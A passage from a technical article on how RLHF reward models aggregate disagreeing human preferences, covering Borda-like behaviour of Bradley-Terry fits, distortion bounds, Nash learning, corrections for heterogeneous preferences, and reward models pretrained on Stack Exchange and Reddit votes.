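The other comparisons cause this. B beats C 90% of the time with one joke, which on its own would make a joke worth 2.2. A has three jokes, so at 2.2 each it should beat C more than 99% of the time, but it also wins only 90%. The model cannot represent three jokes winning no more votes than one. It can only lower A's score by subtracting something for A's ten facts. The unanimous preference for D over C pushes b in the other direction, but a single fact barely changes the prediction for that pair, while ten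 facts greatly change the predictions for A.

This couldn't happen if each answer's score could be set freely. If everyone ranks D above C, then D beats any third answer at least as often as C does, and it beats C every time, so D has the higher Borda score.

The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses, so switching to another common loss doesn't avoid the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer reward models. The theorem proves that bad cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for weighted-sum models that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the Bradley-Terry fit, on both synthetic and real preference data. A large network could also learn new features, such as whether an answer contains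 any jokes at all, and that feature alone would resolve the conflict in the example.

### Conditions under which the axioms hold

Results like these are puzzling because RLHF has worked well in practice. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues attribute this success to the common use of one label per comparison. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and an answer's average win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won, so Borda and Copeland become the same rule.

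But the answer that wins the recorded comparisons need not be the one most people prefer. Suppose one randomly chosen person judges each pair in the five-person example. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, yet A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. B is therefore more likely than A to come first. Over many similar prompts, the labels average out and again give the Borda ranking.

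Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental, a result of paying for only one label per comparison. They also note that unanimity can still fail with one label per pair. If the labels on three answers form a cycle, the fit gives all three the same score, even though each pair's only label favours one of them. They don't consider this serious, because no ranking could satisfy all three labels.

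Xiao and colleagues also propose a stricter standard that suits language models, which produce a range of answers instead of a single winner. It requires dividing people into groups whose members have compatible preferences, working out how often each group would want each answer, and averaging the results, weighted by group size. In the five-person example, the model should give A 60% of the time and B 40%. With the standard fit, β = 1 and a base model that gives all three answers equally often, the model instead gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, although C is nobody's first choice. They prove that RLHF fails this standard in general.

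### From ideal fits to trained networks

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the Borda result on an artificial problem in which each answer was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an answer was worth a to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth 2a to half the people and nothing to the other half. The average utility is therefore a for every answer, and rises smoothly past 0.8. The Borda score drops at 0.8 from about 0.9 to about 0.45, because half the people rank answers from that point upwards at the bottom. The scores they learned from comparisons followed the Borda score closely and departed from the average utility.

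In that experiment the network learned from a single number, and the comparisons covered the whole range. Preference data for a chatbot is much sparser, so the network has to generalise from similar answers. If it does this well, the comparison pool is in effect a large set of related answers to related prompts, and the Borda ranking is a reasonable guide to the result. Otherwise, the network may score long or confident answers highly for reasons that have little to do with vote aggregation.

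The proofs also assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss, but developers often stop early to keep the model from memorising the data. The equation for the fitted scores applies only to answers in the pool. Outside the pool, an error can come from disagreement between people or from the network inaccurately scoring an answer that everyone would have disliked.

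## How much average benefit is lost by training on a pooled score

The students in the grant example always picked the answer they valued more, so their choices didn't show how much more they valued it. Real annotators are less consistent, and their inconsistency can show how strong their preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers A to B will still pick B fairly often, while someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. If a developer could ask one person about the same two answers a hundred times, and get a fresh judgment each time, the developer could tell how strongly she preferred A from how often she picked it.

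Preference data usually contain one judgment from each of many people, and averaging over people loses this information. Suppose 30% of people prefer A by 5 and 70% prefer B by 1, where someone who prefers an answer by d picks it with probability σ(d). The first group picks A 99.3% of the time and the second group picks it 26.9% of the time, so A's win rate is

0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.486.

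A population in which everyone prefers B by 0.055 produces the same win rate, because σ(−0.055) is also 0.486. If each person makes only one comparison, we can't distinguish the two populations however much data we collect, and a reward model will score B above A by 0.055 in both. But in the first population, A is better on average by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8.

This happens because σ flattens for large gaps. If the 30% preferred A by 50 instead of 5, A's win rate would rise only to 0.488. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises for every rule linking utilities to choices except a straight line. With a straight line, each extra unit of utility would add the same amount to the win rate, so the average gap could be calculated from the win rate.

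### The best that any method can guarantee

A developer who can't identify the best answer might still get close to it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how close. They assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability σ(η·(u(x) − u(y))), where η is how reliably people pick the answer they value more. (They and several later papers write β for η.) The distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all possible populations, of the ratio

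best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model's answers,

given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of what it could have had.

On this scale, the 30–70 case has η = 5. The 30% group values A at 1 and B at 0, and the 70% group values A at 0 and B at 0.2. The average value is 0.30 for A and 0.14 for B, so always giving A would produce 2.1 times the average benefit of a method that always gives B.

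Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The limit gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their inconsistency was the only evidence of how strongly they felt.

The proof sets η = 5 and uses a population for which no method can identify the best answer from the comparisons. There are many possible answers, one of which is special. About 2.5% of people value the special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group picks the special answer almost every time, and the large group picks against it 51% of the time, just enough to cancel this out. Everyone is indifferent between any two of the other answers, so those comparisons split evenly too. The data therefore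 look like coin tosses, and a developer can only guess which answer is special. The special answer's average utility is about 0.025, while every other answer's is just under 0.01, so a wrong guess reduces average utility by a factor of about 2.5.

If each person made several comparisons, a method could look for the few people who pick one particular answer whenever they see it. Gölz and colleagues show that the usual voting rules would still fail. They adjust the population so that this answer, which is the best one, narrowly loses every majority contest. Any rule that never selects such an answer, such as the Borda rule, therefore misses the best one.

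### What RLHF guarantees

Without a penalty for leaving the base model, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion is at least about η for large η, and at most the square of the general limit, a bound of order η². Alipour and Goyal later proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) that the Borda rule's distortion is at most twice the general limit, at least when every answer is equally common in the pool. This newer bound is lower than the earlier one once η exceeds about 3.8, and the table uses whichever is lower.

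| η | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | No method can guarantee less than | RLHF without a penalty is never worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, which developers get by training on majority labels. Reducing each comparison to its majority therefore loses little average benefit in the worst case, even though it discards the size of the majority. Both results depend on people choosing with some noise. In the older theory of voting, where people rank the options exactly according to how much they value them, neither rule has a finite bound.

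The penalty makes RLHF's worst case much worse. With the penalty, a fair test compares the trained model with the best model that stays equally close to the base model. Gölz and colleagues describe a population roughly like the following, with three answers and η = 10.

- Out of every 1,000 people, 999 value answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0.
- The remaining person values b at 1 and the other two at 0.
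- The base model gives a and b equally often and almost never gives c.

The penalty rules out c, so training can only lead to a, with an average utility of 0.1, or b, with an average utility of 0.001.

Suppose the comparison data came from a different source, where c is about 20,000 times as common as a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins about 10 times in 10,000, because of the one person who loves it, and a wins about 6 times. So b scores about 0.5 higher, and training the language model hard enough on this score makes it give b almost every time. The average utility is then a hundredth of what a would have given. People would choose a over b 73% of the time, but the data contain hardly any comparisons between the two.

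With examples like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, the distortion can't be bounded by any function of η. They consider this a warning for Arena, the public site for comparing models, because it ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

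### Nash learning and majority cycles

Nash learning, the method of Munos and colleagues that predicts win rates instead of scores, avoids this problem. It treats training as a game between two language models. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a random person prefers an answer from model π to an answer from model π′. The goal is the π that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

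The opponent π′ is chosen to beat π as often as possible. Since both players have the same options, there is always a π that no opponent beats more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers get close to such a π by self-play, training the language model against versions of itself.

If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, Nash learning without a penalty always gives that answer. If the majorities form a cycle, it randomizes among answers instead. Suppose 25% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and 35% rank them C, A, B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 75% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of each answer in the pool, C has the highest Borda score, so RLHF without a penalty always gives C. An opponent that always gave B would beat this RLHF policy 65% of the time.

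The solution to the game is to give A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. Each share is proportional to the majority margin between the other two answers, and those margins are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Against an opponent that always gives A, this mixture wins with probability

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.5,

counting A against A as a tie. The same sum for B and for C also comes to 0.5, so no opponent can do better than break even. Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965.

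Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion equals the general limit, with or without the penalty. Let U be average utility. For any two answers x and y, they show that

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ η · (L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)), where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

L measures the slope of σ at zero, where a little extra utility changes the most choices. The smaller number ℓ measures its average slope between zero and the largest possible gap. Suppose the opponent is the model with the highest average utility among those that stay close enough to the base model. Nash learning's answers win at least half the time against it, so the left side, averaged over both models' answers, is at least zero. Therefore L·U(Nash) ≥ ℓ·U(best), and the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals the general limit.

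The argument still holds with the penalty, because the penalty also restricts the opponent. In the example with a, b and c, the opponent can hardly ever play c, so the result depends on the direct comparison of a and b, and Nash learning picks a.

Part of the advantage comes from randomising. Alipour and Goyal show that any rule that always picks a single winner has a distortion of at least about 5η/8 if it uses only win margins rounded to a fixed precision. Nash learning also shares RLHF's weakness to near-copies of an answer. Adding an exact copy makes no difference to a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can change it, however close the copy is.

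In the original 30–70 case, B wins 51.4% of the comparisons, so Nash learning still gives B every time, just as RLHF does.

### When the compared answers come from the base model

The exponential example needed comparison data very different from the base model's answers. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when developers sample the compared answers from the base model, as they commonly do. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) answer this question largely in RLHF's favour in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They prove that when the compared answers follow the same distribution as the base model's, RLHF's distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

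When the distributions differ, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to η·B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the base model. The logarithm makes the distortion grow slowly as the mismatch increases. B is about 7 if the two differ by a factor of up to 1,000, and about 14 if they differ by a factor of up to a million. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers could easily have a mismatch of this kind.

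The result applies to RLHF with reward clipping, which replaces any score beyond a set limit with the limit itself. The example with a, b and c shows how this can help. If c's score is 0, then b scores about −6.9 and a about −7.4. Those scores rest on a handful of wins against c and are weak evidence of how a and b compare with each other. If the developer replaces every score below −5 with −5, a and b tie, and RLHF keeps the base model's even split between them. Average utility is then about 0.05, which is half of what was achievable, compared with a hundredth without clipping. However, clipping also removes genuine differences between low-scoring answers.

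The theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* shows that a distortion of order η is close to the best that any method can guarantee from anonymous comparisons. At η = 10, even the best guarantee allows average benefit to fall to a fifth of the best possible. This is a weaker result than the paper's conference summary suggests, which describes the matched case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model.

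### What a second answer from the same person reveals

The general limit assumes one comparison per person. A second comparison from each person can separate two populations that look identical after the first. If everyone in the 30–70 population judges A and B twice, independently, 35% pick A both times. If everyone instead preferred B by 0.055, only 24% would.

Asking each person about two different pairs of answers is more practical than asking about the same pair twice, because people may remember their first choice and repeat it. Halpern and colleagues recently reported that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences if each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A developer could then train for the highest average utility, or for an objective that spreads the benefit more evenly.

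Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also distinguish populations that look identical in pairwise votes. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But if people pick the best of the three, nobody in the first population chooses B, while a third of the second does. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues have shown that three-way choices identify preferences almost completely under suitable assumptions. How long a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly she feels.

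Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use linked comparisons to correct DPO, the method that trains a language model without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO in effect treats the win rate as σ of the average utility gap. In the 30–70 case the average gap is 0.8, which would mean that A wins 69% of the time, when it really wins 49%. The correction adds a term for disagreement:

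win rate ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where d is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. With V = 7.56, the corrected figure is 38%. It overshoots, but it halves the error.

The developer has to estimate V, and Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator can't do this from anonymous data. Their method needs pairs of comparisons by the same person, which they use to train a second model to predict how the two choices are related. In a small simulation, the correction moved DPO's output towards the ideal, and making it stronger than the theory prescribes helped further.

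They also considered much richer data, in which one person of each type judges every pair. Suppose there are three equally common types, one preferring A by 5 and two preferring B by 1. All three pick A about 7.2% of the time and B about 0.36% of the time. The ratio is about 20 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, the sum of the three gaps (5 − 1 − 1). Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap of 1. A version of DPO trained only on unanimous verdicts therefore learns the average utility.

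In this example, it throws away more than 92% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the language model directly can reliably find the right answer only if it ignores every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids this, but takes more training and storage.

The researchers tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations, with three simulated user types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous verdicts matched it on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get a label for every pair, the researchers redrew the three simulated verdicts until they agreed. Doing this with real annotators would be expensive, and the test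 does not account for that expense, which is the method's main cost.

### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

A developer who has only anonymous comparisons can make progress by assuming something about how people differ. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that differences are symmetric, so for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Many standard economic models of consumer choice satisfy this condition.

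Under symmetry, a majority prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher average utility. If the averages are equal, people's deviations cancel and the comparison splits exactly 50–50. Any increase in A's average utility from there raises its win rate above one half.

The standard loss can still give the wrong ranking under this assumption, because it has to fit many pairs at once and does not weigh everyone equally. Aouad and colleagues analyse the case where utilities are weighted sums of features and the differences between the compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of people's own weights that counts people more when their choices are less predictable. People with stronger preferences choose more predictably, so they have less influence. On a single pair, someone who prefers A by 1 has a choice variance of 0.20, while someone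 who prefers it by 5 has a variance of 0.0066, about a thirtieth as much.

The sign estimator replaces the standard loss with a count of the comparisons the reward model gets wrong. Every mistake counts equally, whether the predicted gap was 0.1 or 10, so the best fit follows the majority on each pair. When utilities are weighted sums of features, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The method recovers the order of the average utilities but not their overall scale, so the developer still has to decide how strongly RLHF should optimize the reward.

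Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people modelled on real ones, without making their preferences symmetric. Its ranking differed from the population's true average on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for standard training. It also compared favourably with methods that keep track of individual users. But the symmetry assumption can fail badly. In the 30–70 case, a minority strongly prefers A and the majority weakly prefers B, so the sign estimator picks B.

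### Guarantees for overlapping groups

So far, every user has received answers from the same distribution. A chatbot with user accounts often has information about who is asking, and can answer different people differently. If half of its users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half value A at 0 and B at 1, any policy that answers everyone the same way has an average utility of 0.5, while one that uses information about which half a user belongs to can reach 1.

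When the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately on each. Overlap makes this harder, because a Spanish-speaking nurse belongs to two groups but can receive only one distribution of answers. Training separately on every combination of groups would split the data too finely, since 20 groups can produce about a million combinations.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that needs only one comparison per user. The method keeps a distribution over answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the distributions of all her groups, asks her to compare two answers, and updates those groups' distributions from her choice. With enough data, the distortion in every group is at most the general limit, measured against the best single distribution for that group. The data required grows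 only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it doubles if the smallest group is half as large.

If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can guarantee more than this. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the penalty allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and used held-out ratings to measure how well each group did. The worst-off group received about 93% of its best achievable average with their method and about 78% with ordinary Nash learning, corresponding to average distortions of 1.08 and 1.28. The test was easy in some ways, with only four options and no language model to train.

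### Worst cases and typical cases

A distortion bound describes the worst possible population and doesn't measure how often real populations come close to it. Computing the bound also requires knowing η, which nobody can determine from anonymous comparisons.

The ratio can also be misleading because it depends on where the utility scale starts. In the 30–70 case with η = 5, the averages were 0.30 and 0.14, a ratio of 2.1. If every answer were worth an extra 1 to everyone, the averages would be 1.30 and 1.14, a ratio of only 1.14, but people would make the same choices and lose the same 0.16. In the population that defeats every method, the ratio is 2.5, but the loss is only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

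A method with a better worst-case bound can still do worse for some populations. In the earlier five-person example, where A beats B by 3–2, Nash learning without a penalty always gives A, while RLHF gives B if all three answers are equally common in the pool. If the three people only slightly prefer A to B and the other two strongly dislike A, RLHF produces the higher average utility.

Experiments on simulated people provide some evidence about less extreme cases. Standard reward models ranked pairs in line with the true average about 90% of the time in Shirali and colleagues' experiments and 88% of the time in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. However, the researchers chose how the simulated people differed, and these error rates don't measure how much the errors reduced utility.

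Shirali and colleagues also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimating utilities for groups of respondents from the answers they chose. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda rule ranked the third of the four options highest, although no political group ranked it first. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, and was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people who leaned towards neither party.

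## Models trained on forum votes and what the votes record

Forum votes are the largest free source of preference data for developers. Millions of replies on Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, have public scores. These scores are anonymous and pooled, like the comparisons in the theorems above, but they also depend on factors the theorems leave out, such as how many people saw each reply and what score it already had when they saw it.

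### Votes as a first stage of training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage called preference model pre-training. It comes after ordinary language-model training and before the final fitting to a small set of human comparisons. In this stage, the model learns to predict which of two public texts did better. For Stack Exchange, the researchers gave each answer

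score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer.

Each answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to the nearest integer, with a point added if the asker accepted it. Answers with a negative total scored −1. For each question, two answers with different scores were sampled and the higher-scoring one was labelled better, which produced 5.8 million training pairs. Because the scale is logarithmic, an answer needs roughly twice as many votes to gain a point. Answers with 15 and 14 upvotes both score 4 and can't form a pair, while an answer with 11 upvotes (a score of 4) beats one with 8 (a score of 3). An accepted answer with 7 upvotes ties with an unaccepted one that has 15, so the asker's choice can offset the votes of eight other people.

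The researchers added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, from subreddits (topic forums) they considered high-quality, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets of other kinds, including summaries ranked by paid workers and judgments about ethics. When they fine-tuned on 500 comparisons, the earlier training stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the benefit was smaller. The forum data helped even when it had little obvious similarity to the final task.

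Training on the vote comparisons alone helped only when there was very little fine-tuning data. With more data, the models did worse than if they had skipped this stage. The stage worked reliably only when the model also learned to imitate the better text in each pair. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on comparisons learns trivial features, such as length.

Discarding the ranking also improved results. Each pair A > B was turned into two new comparisons: A labeled "good" beats A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" beats B labeled "good". A model trained this way learns to sort texts into two classes instead of placing them on a scale. On average, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by 5 points with 500 comparisons and by 2 points with 5,000.

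Their explanation is that the model has to unlearn the forum's ranking because it differs from the ranking in the final task. To test this, they put 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order, pre-trained models on scrambled versions, and then fine-tuned them on the original. Pre-training helped less the more scrambled the order was, and a badly scrambled order was worse than no pre-training. The good/bad labels did about as well as a moderately scrambled order.

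A model trained on forum votes can do worse than chance on a new task. In a Microsoft experiment reported in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model (220 million parameters) on Stack Exchange upvotes, then used it to compare answers that language models had written to 500 difficult research questions. It agreed with the majority of human judges on 38.3% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The judges preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, and on those pairs the model agreed with them 28% of the time.

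A score this far below chance means the model had learned a consistent pattern that tended to favor the wrong answer. Rosset and colleagues blame noise in the votes, the difference in style between human and machine writing, and the lack of off-topic answers on Stack Exchange. They added comparisons built to reward particular qualities, such as relevance, use of evidence and thoroughness, and agreement rose to 66.8%. Unlike the vote data, the new comparisons included machine-written answers, so part of the improvement may come simply from training on that kind of text.

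### Reddit pairs and the time of posting

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from baking to legal advice. In all vote data, earlier comments have more time to collect votes. According to its documentation, the dataset tries to correct for this by including a pair only if the comment with the higher score was written later. Readers presumably liked that comment more, since it won despite having been visible for less time. If the earlier comment scored higher, the reason could be either quality or time, so the dataset excludes the pair.

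Suppose e people see a comment and a fraction u of them upvote it, so its total is V = e·u. For a later comment A and an earlier comment B, if V(A) > V(B) and e(A) ≤ e(B), then u(A) > u(B). The rule therefore orders the upvote rates correctly whenever the later comment has no more readers than the earlier one. It can fail if the earlier comment was posted at four in the morning, or if Reddit moved the later one up the page after a few quick votes.

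Even when the assumption holds, the rule changes the size of the score gap that a reward model learns. Suppose that, across many similar pairs, A would outscore B 69% of the time if both had the same number of readers, but being posted later cuts A's chance of winning to 40% and B's from 31% to 11%. If each comment is the later one equally often, A wins 40/(40 + 11), or 78%, of the pairs that the rule keeps, which are those in which the later comment won. The fitted gap is then log(40/11), or 1.3, compared with 0.8 under equal exposure. A larger disadvantage from posting later leaves fewer pairs and exaggerates the gap further, because the weaker comment almost never wins when it is posted later.

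The documentation reports that a language model fine-tuned on all the subreddits predicts which comment scored higher 72–73% of the time, and between 65% and 80% of the time on individual subreddits. It warns that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, for example when it is trained on cooking questions and tested on questions about cars. It also suggests training only on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score. On the cooking forum, combining this filter with a limit of five pairs per post improved accuracy on most test pairs.

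### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

In *WorldPM*, a much larger study by Alibaba's Qwen team with Fudan University, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models keep improving with more votes, as language models do with more text. They first compared three forums, taking 800,000 pairs of replies with different net votes from each. They trained a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on standard benchmarks for reward models. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ordered correctly.

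| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by Arena users | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Questions with known answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

RMB consists mainly of GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, while the last two benchmarks mix conversation, code, reasoning and safety. The model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored highest of the three forum models on every test, and on most tests it roughly matched or beat ArmoRM, a public reward model trained for general use.

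Most surprisingly, training on mathematics votes alone produced almost the same results as training on votes from the whole network, including when predicting the choices of Arena users, who mostly ask about other things. Training on votes from Stack Overflow, the programming site, worked equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another.

This result may not contradict Stanford's warning about unrelated subreddits, because the two tests are different. Stanford's test measures whether a model can predict which of two car-repair comments Reddit users upvoted, which takes some knowledge of cars and of that forum's habits. Most of the benchmarks require a broader judgment, such as whether an answer contains an error. The Qwen model was also larger and newer, and had already learned much about many subjects from ordinary text. It may have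 needed to learn from the mathematics votes only that people like correct, clear and complete answers.

The size of the vote margin made little difference to accuracy. Training on pairs separated by one or two votes gave 63.1% accuracy on Arena choices, and training on pairs separated by eleven or more gave 62.5%. Results on the other benchmarks changed by a few points in both directions. This is consistent with the theory of the fitted score. If a narrow margin is noisier but still favours the better answer slightly more often than not, training on many such pairs shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps the answers in the same order, and accuracy depends only on that order. RLHF also uses the size of the gaps, which this test didn't measure. Less of the noise averages out in a small dataset, which may be why Stanford's cooking model benefited from wider margins.

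For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They counted the asker's acceptance as one extra vote and didn't correct for when an answer was posted. They measured the loss on three kinds of test sets.

Loss on error-detection tests, where one answer contains a planted mistake, is incomplete or goes off topic, fell steadily with more data for models of every size. On questions with known answers, in mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, results depended on model size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of the six test sets. The middle one improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest improved on all six.

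On tests of subjective preference, every model's loss soon levelled off or began to rise, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one. These tests used the choices of Arena users, ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness.

### Style, disagreement and overconfidence

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains much of this. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. They agreed with voters 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when voters had preferred the shorter one. As training went on, accuracy rose slowly on the second group and stayed about the same on the first. The vote-trained models therefore became less biased towards long answers, and would score lower on any test whose judges kept that bias.

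To check this, Wang and colleagues combined the reward model's score with four measures of style (length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages), choosing the weights that best predicted the judges' choices. Correcting for style changed the results considerably for Arena users and GPT-4. It also put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's judgments. More training data still brought no improvement, which they call an open question.

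The style explanation fits the trained annotators' ratings less well. The style correction hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, so its annotators don't seem to have rewarded length or formatting much. But the loss on HelpSteer2 also didn't fall with more data, so something other than these four features must be limiting the models there.

Disagreement between users limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% the other, no single score can predict more than 70% of their choices, and the loss can't fall below 0.61. A model that had reached this limit on every pair would stop improving however many votes it saw. But the vote-trained models hadn't reached the limit for Arena users. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on two million Stack Exchange pairs predicted 63.1% of these users' choices, while Athene, a public reward model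 with 70 billion parameters, predicted 66.4%, and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 ordinary preference comparisons predicted 67.6%. Arena users therefore share some tastes that models don't learn from Stack Exchange votes.

Overconfidence can make the loss rise, which disagreement alone can't. Models trained on vote totals have a particular reason to be overconfident, because a total magnifies a small majority. If people split 60–40 on a pair of answers, a score gap of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.67 and a gap of 2 gives 0.93, although both gaps favour the majority's answer. As a model gets better at predicting which answer a crowd will put first, its gaps can become too wide for predicting what one person will choose. The style correction also rescaled the scores to fit the judges' choices as well as possible, which should remove most of this problem. Since more data still didn't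 help after the correction, overconfidence may explain the rising loss but not the lack of progress.

Another experiment supports the idea that different judges favor different qualities. Wang and colleagues generated 256 answers to each question in a set and had the reward models choose the best. As training continued, the models chose shorter answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, the largest model's results kept improving until it had seen 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose AI judge is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective, they peaked at 0.6 million pairs and then declined. The two benchmarks also use different questions, so this isn't a clean comparison.

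The vote-trained models did learn something useful about subjective preference. A 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 predicted 62.2% of Arena choices when it started from an ordinary language model and 65.5% when it started from WorldPM. With 800,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, the benefit shrank to less than a percentage point. Askell and colleagues had found the same pattern four years earlier. When the Qwen team used WorldPM as the starting point for a reward model in its own RLHF, the resulting chatbot's scores on an internal benchmark rose from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 56.6 to 64.5 for code. A model seems to learn from votes what makes an answer good in general, and other data can then add the tastes of a particular group.

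Wang and colleagues argue that unpopular or contradictory votes reflect genuine preferences and shouldn't be treated as noise. They used an existing reward model to filter the Stack Exchange data, removing every pair that it ranked differently from the voters. Training on the remaining pairs helped only slightly. Training on only the removed pairs produced a model with reversed preferences, which ordered only about 38% of Arena choices and 20% of RewardBench pairs correctly.

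The reversal doesn't establish that, because the selection would produce it even from meaningless votes. If voters had tossed coins, the removed pairs would still be exactly those in which the coin contradicted the reward model, and anything trained on them would learn the reverse of the reward model's rankings. The experiment better supports the researchers' other conclusion, that filtering with a reward model mostly teaches the new model to imitate the filter. This also makes it hard to interpret the large improvement from the same filter on Quora data, where accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4%.

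### Crowds, editors and gatekeepers

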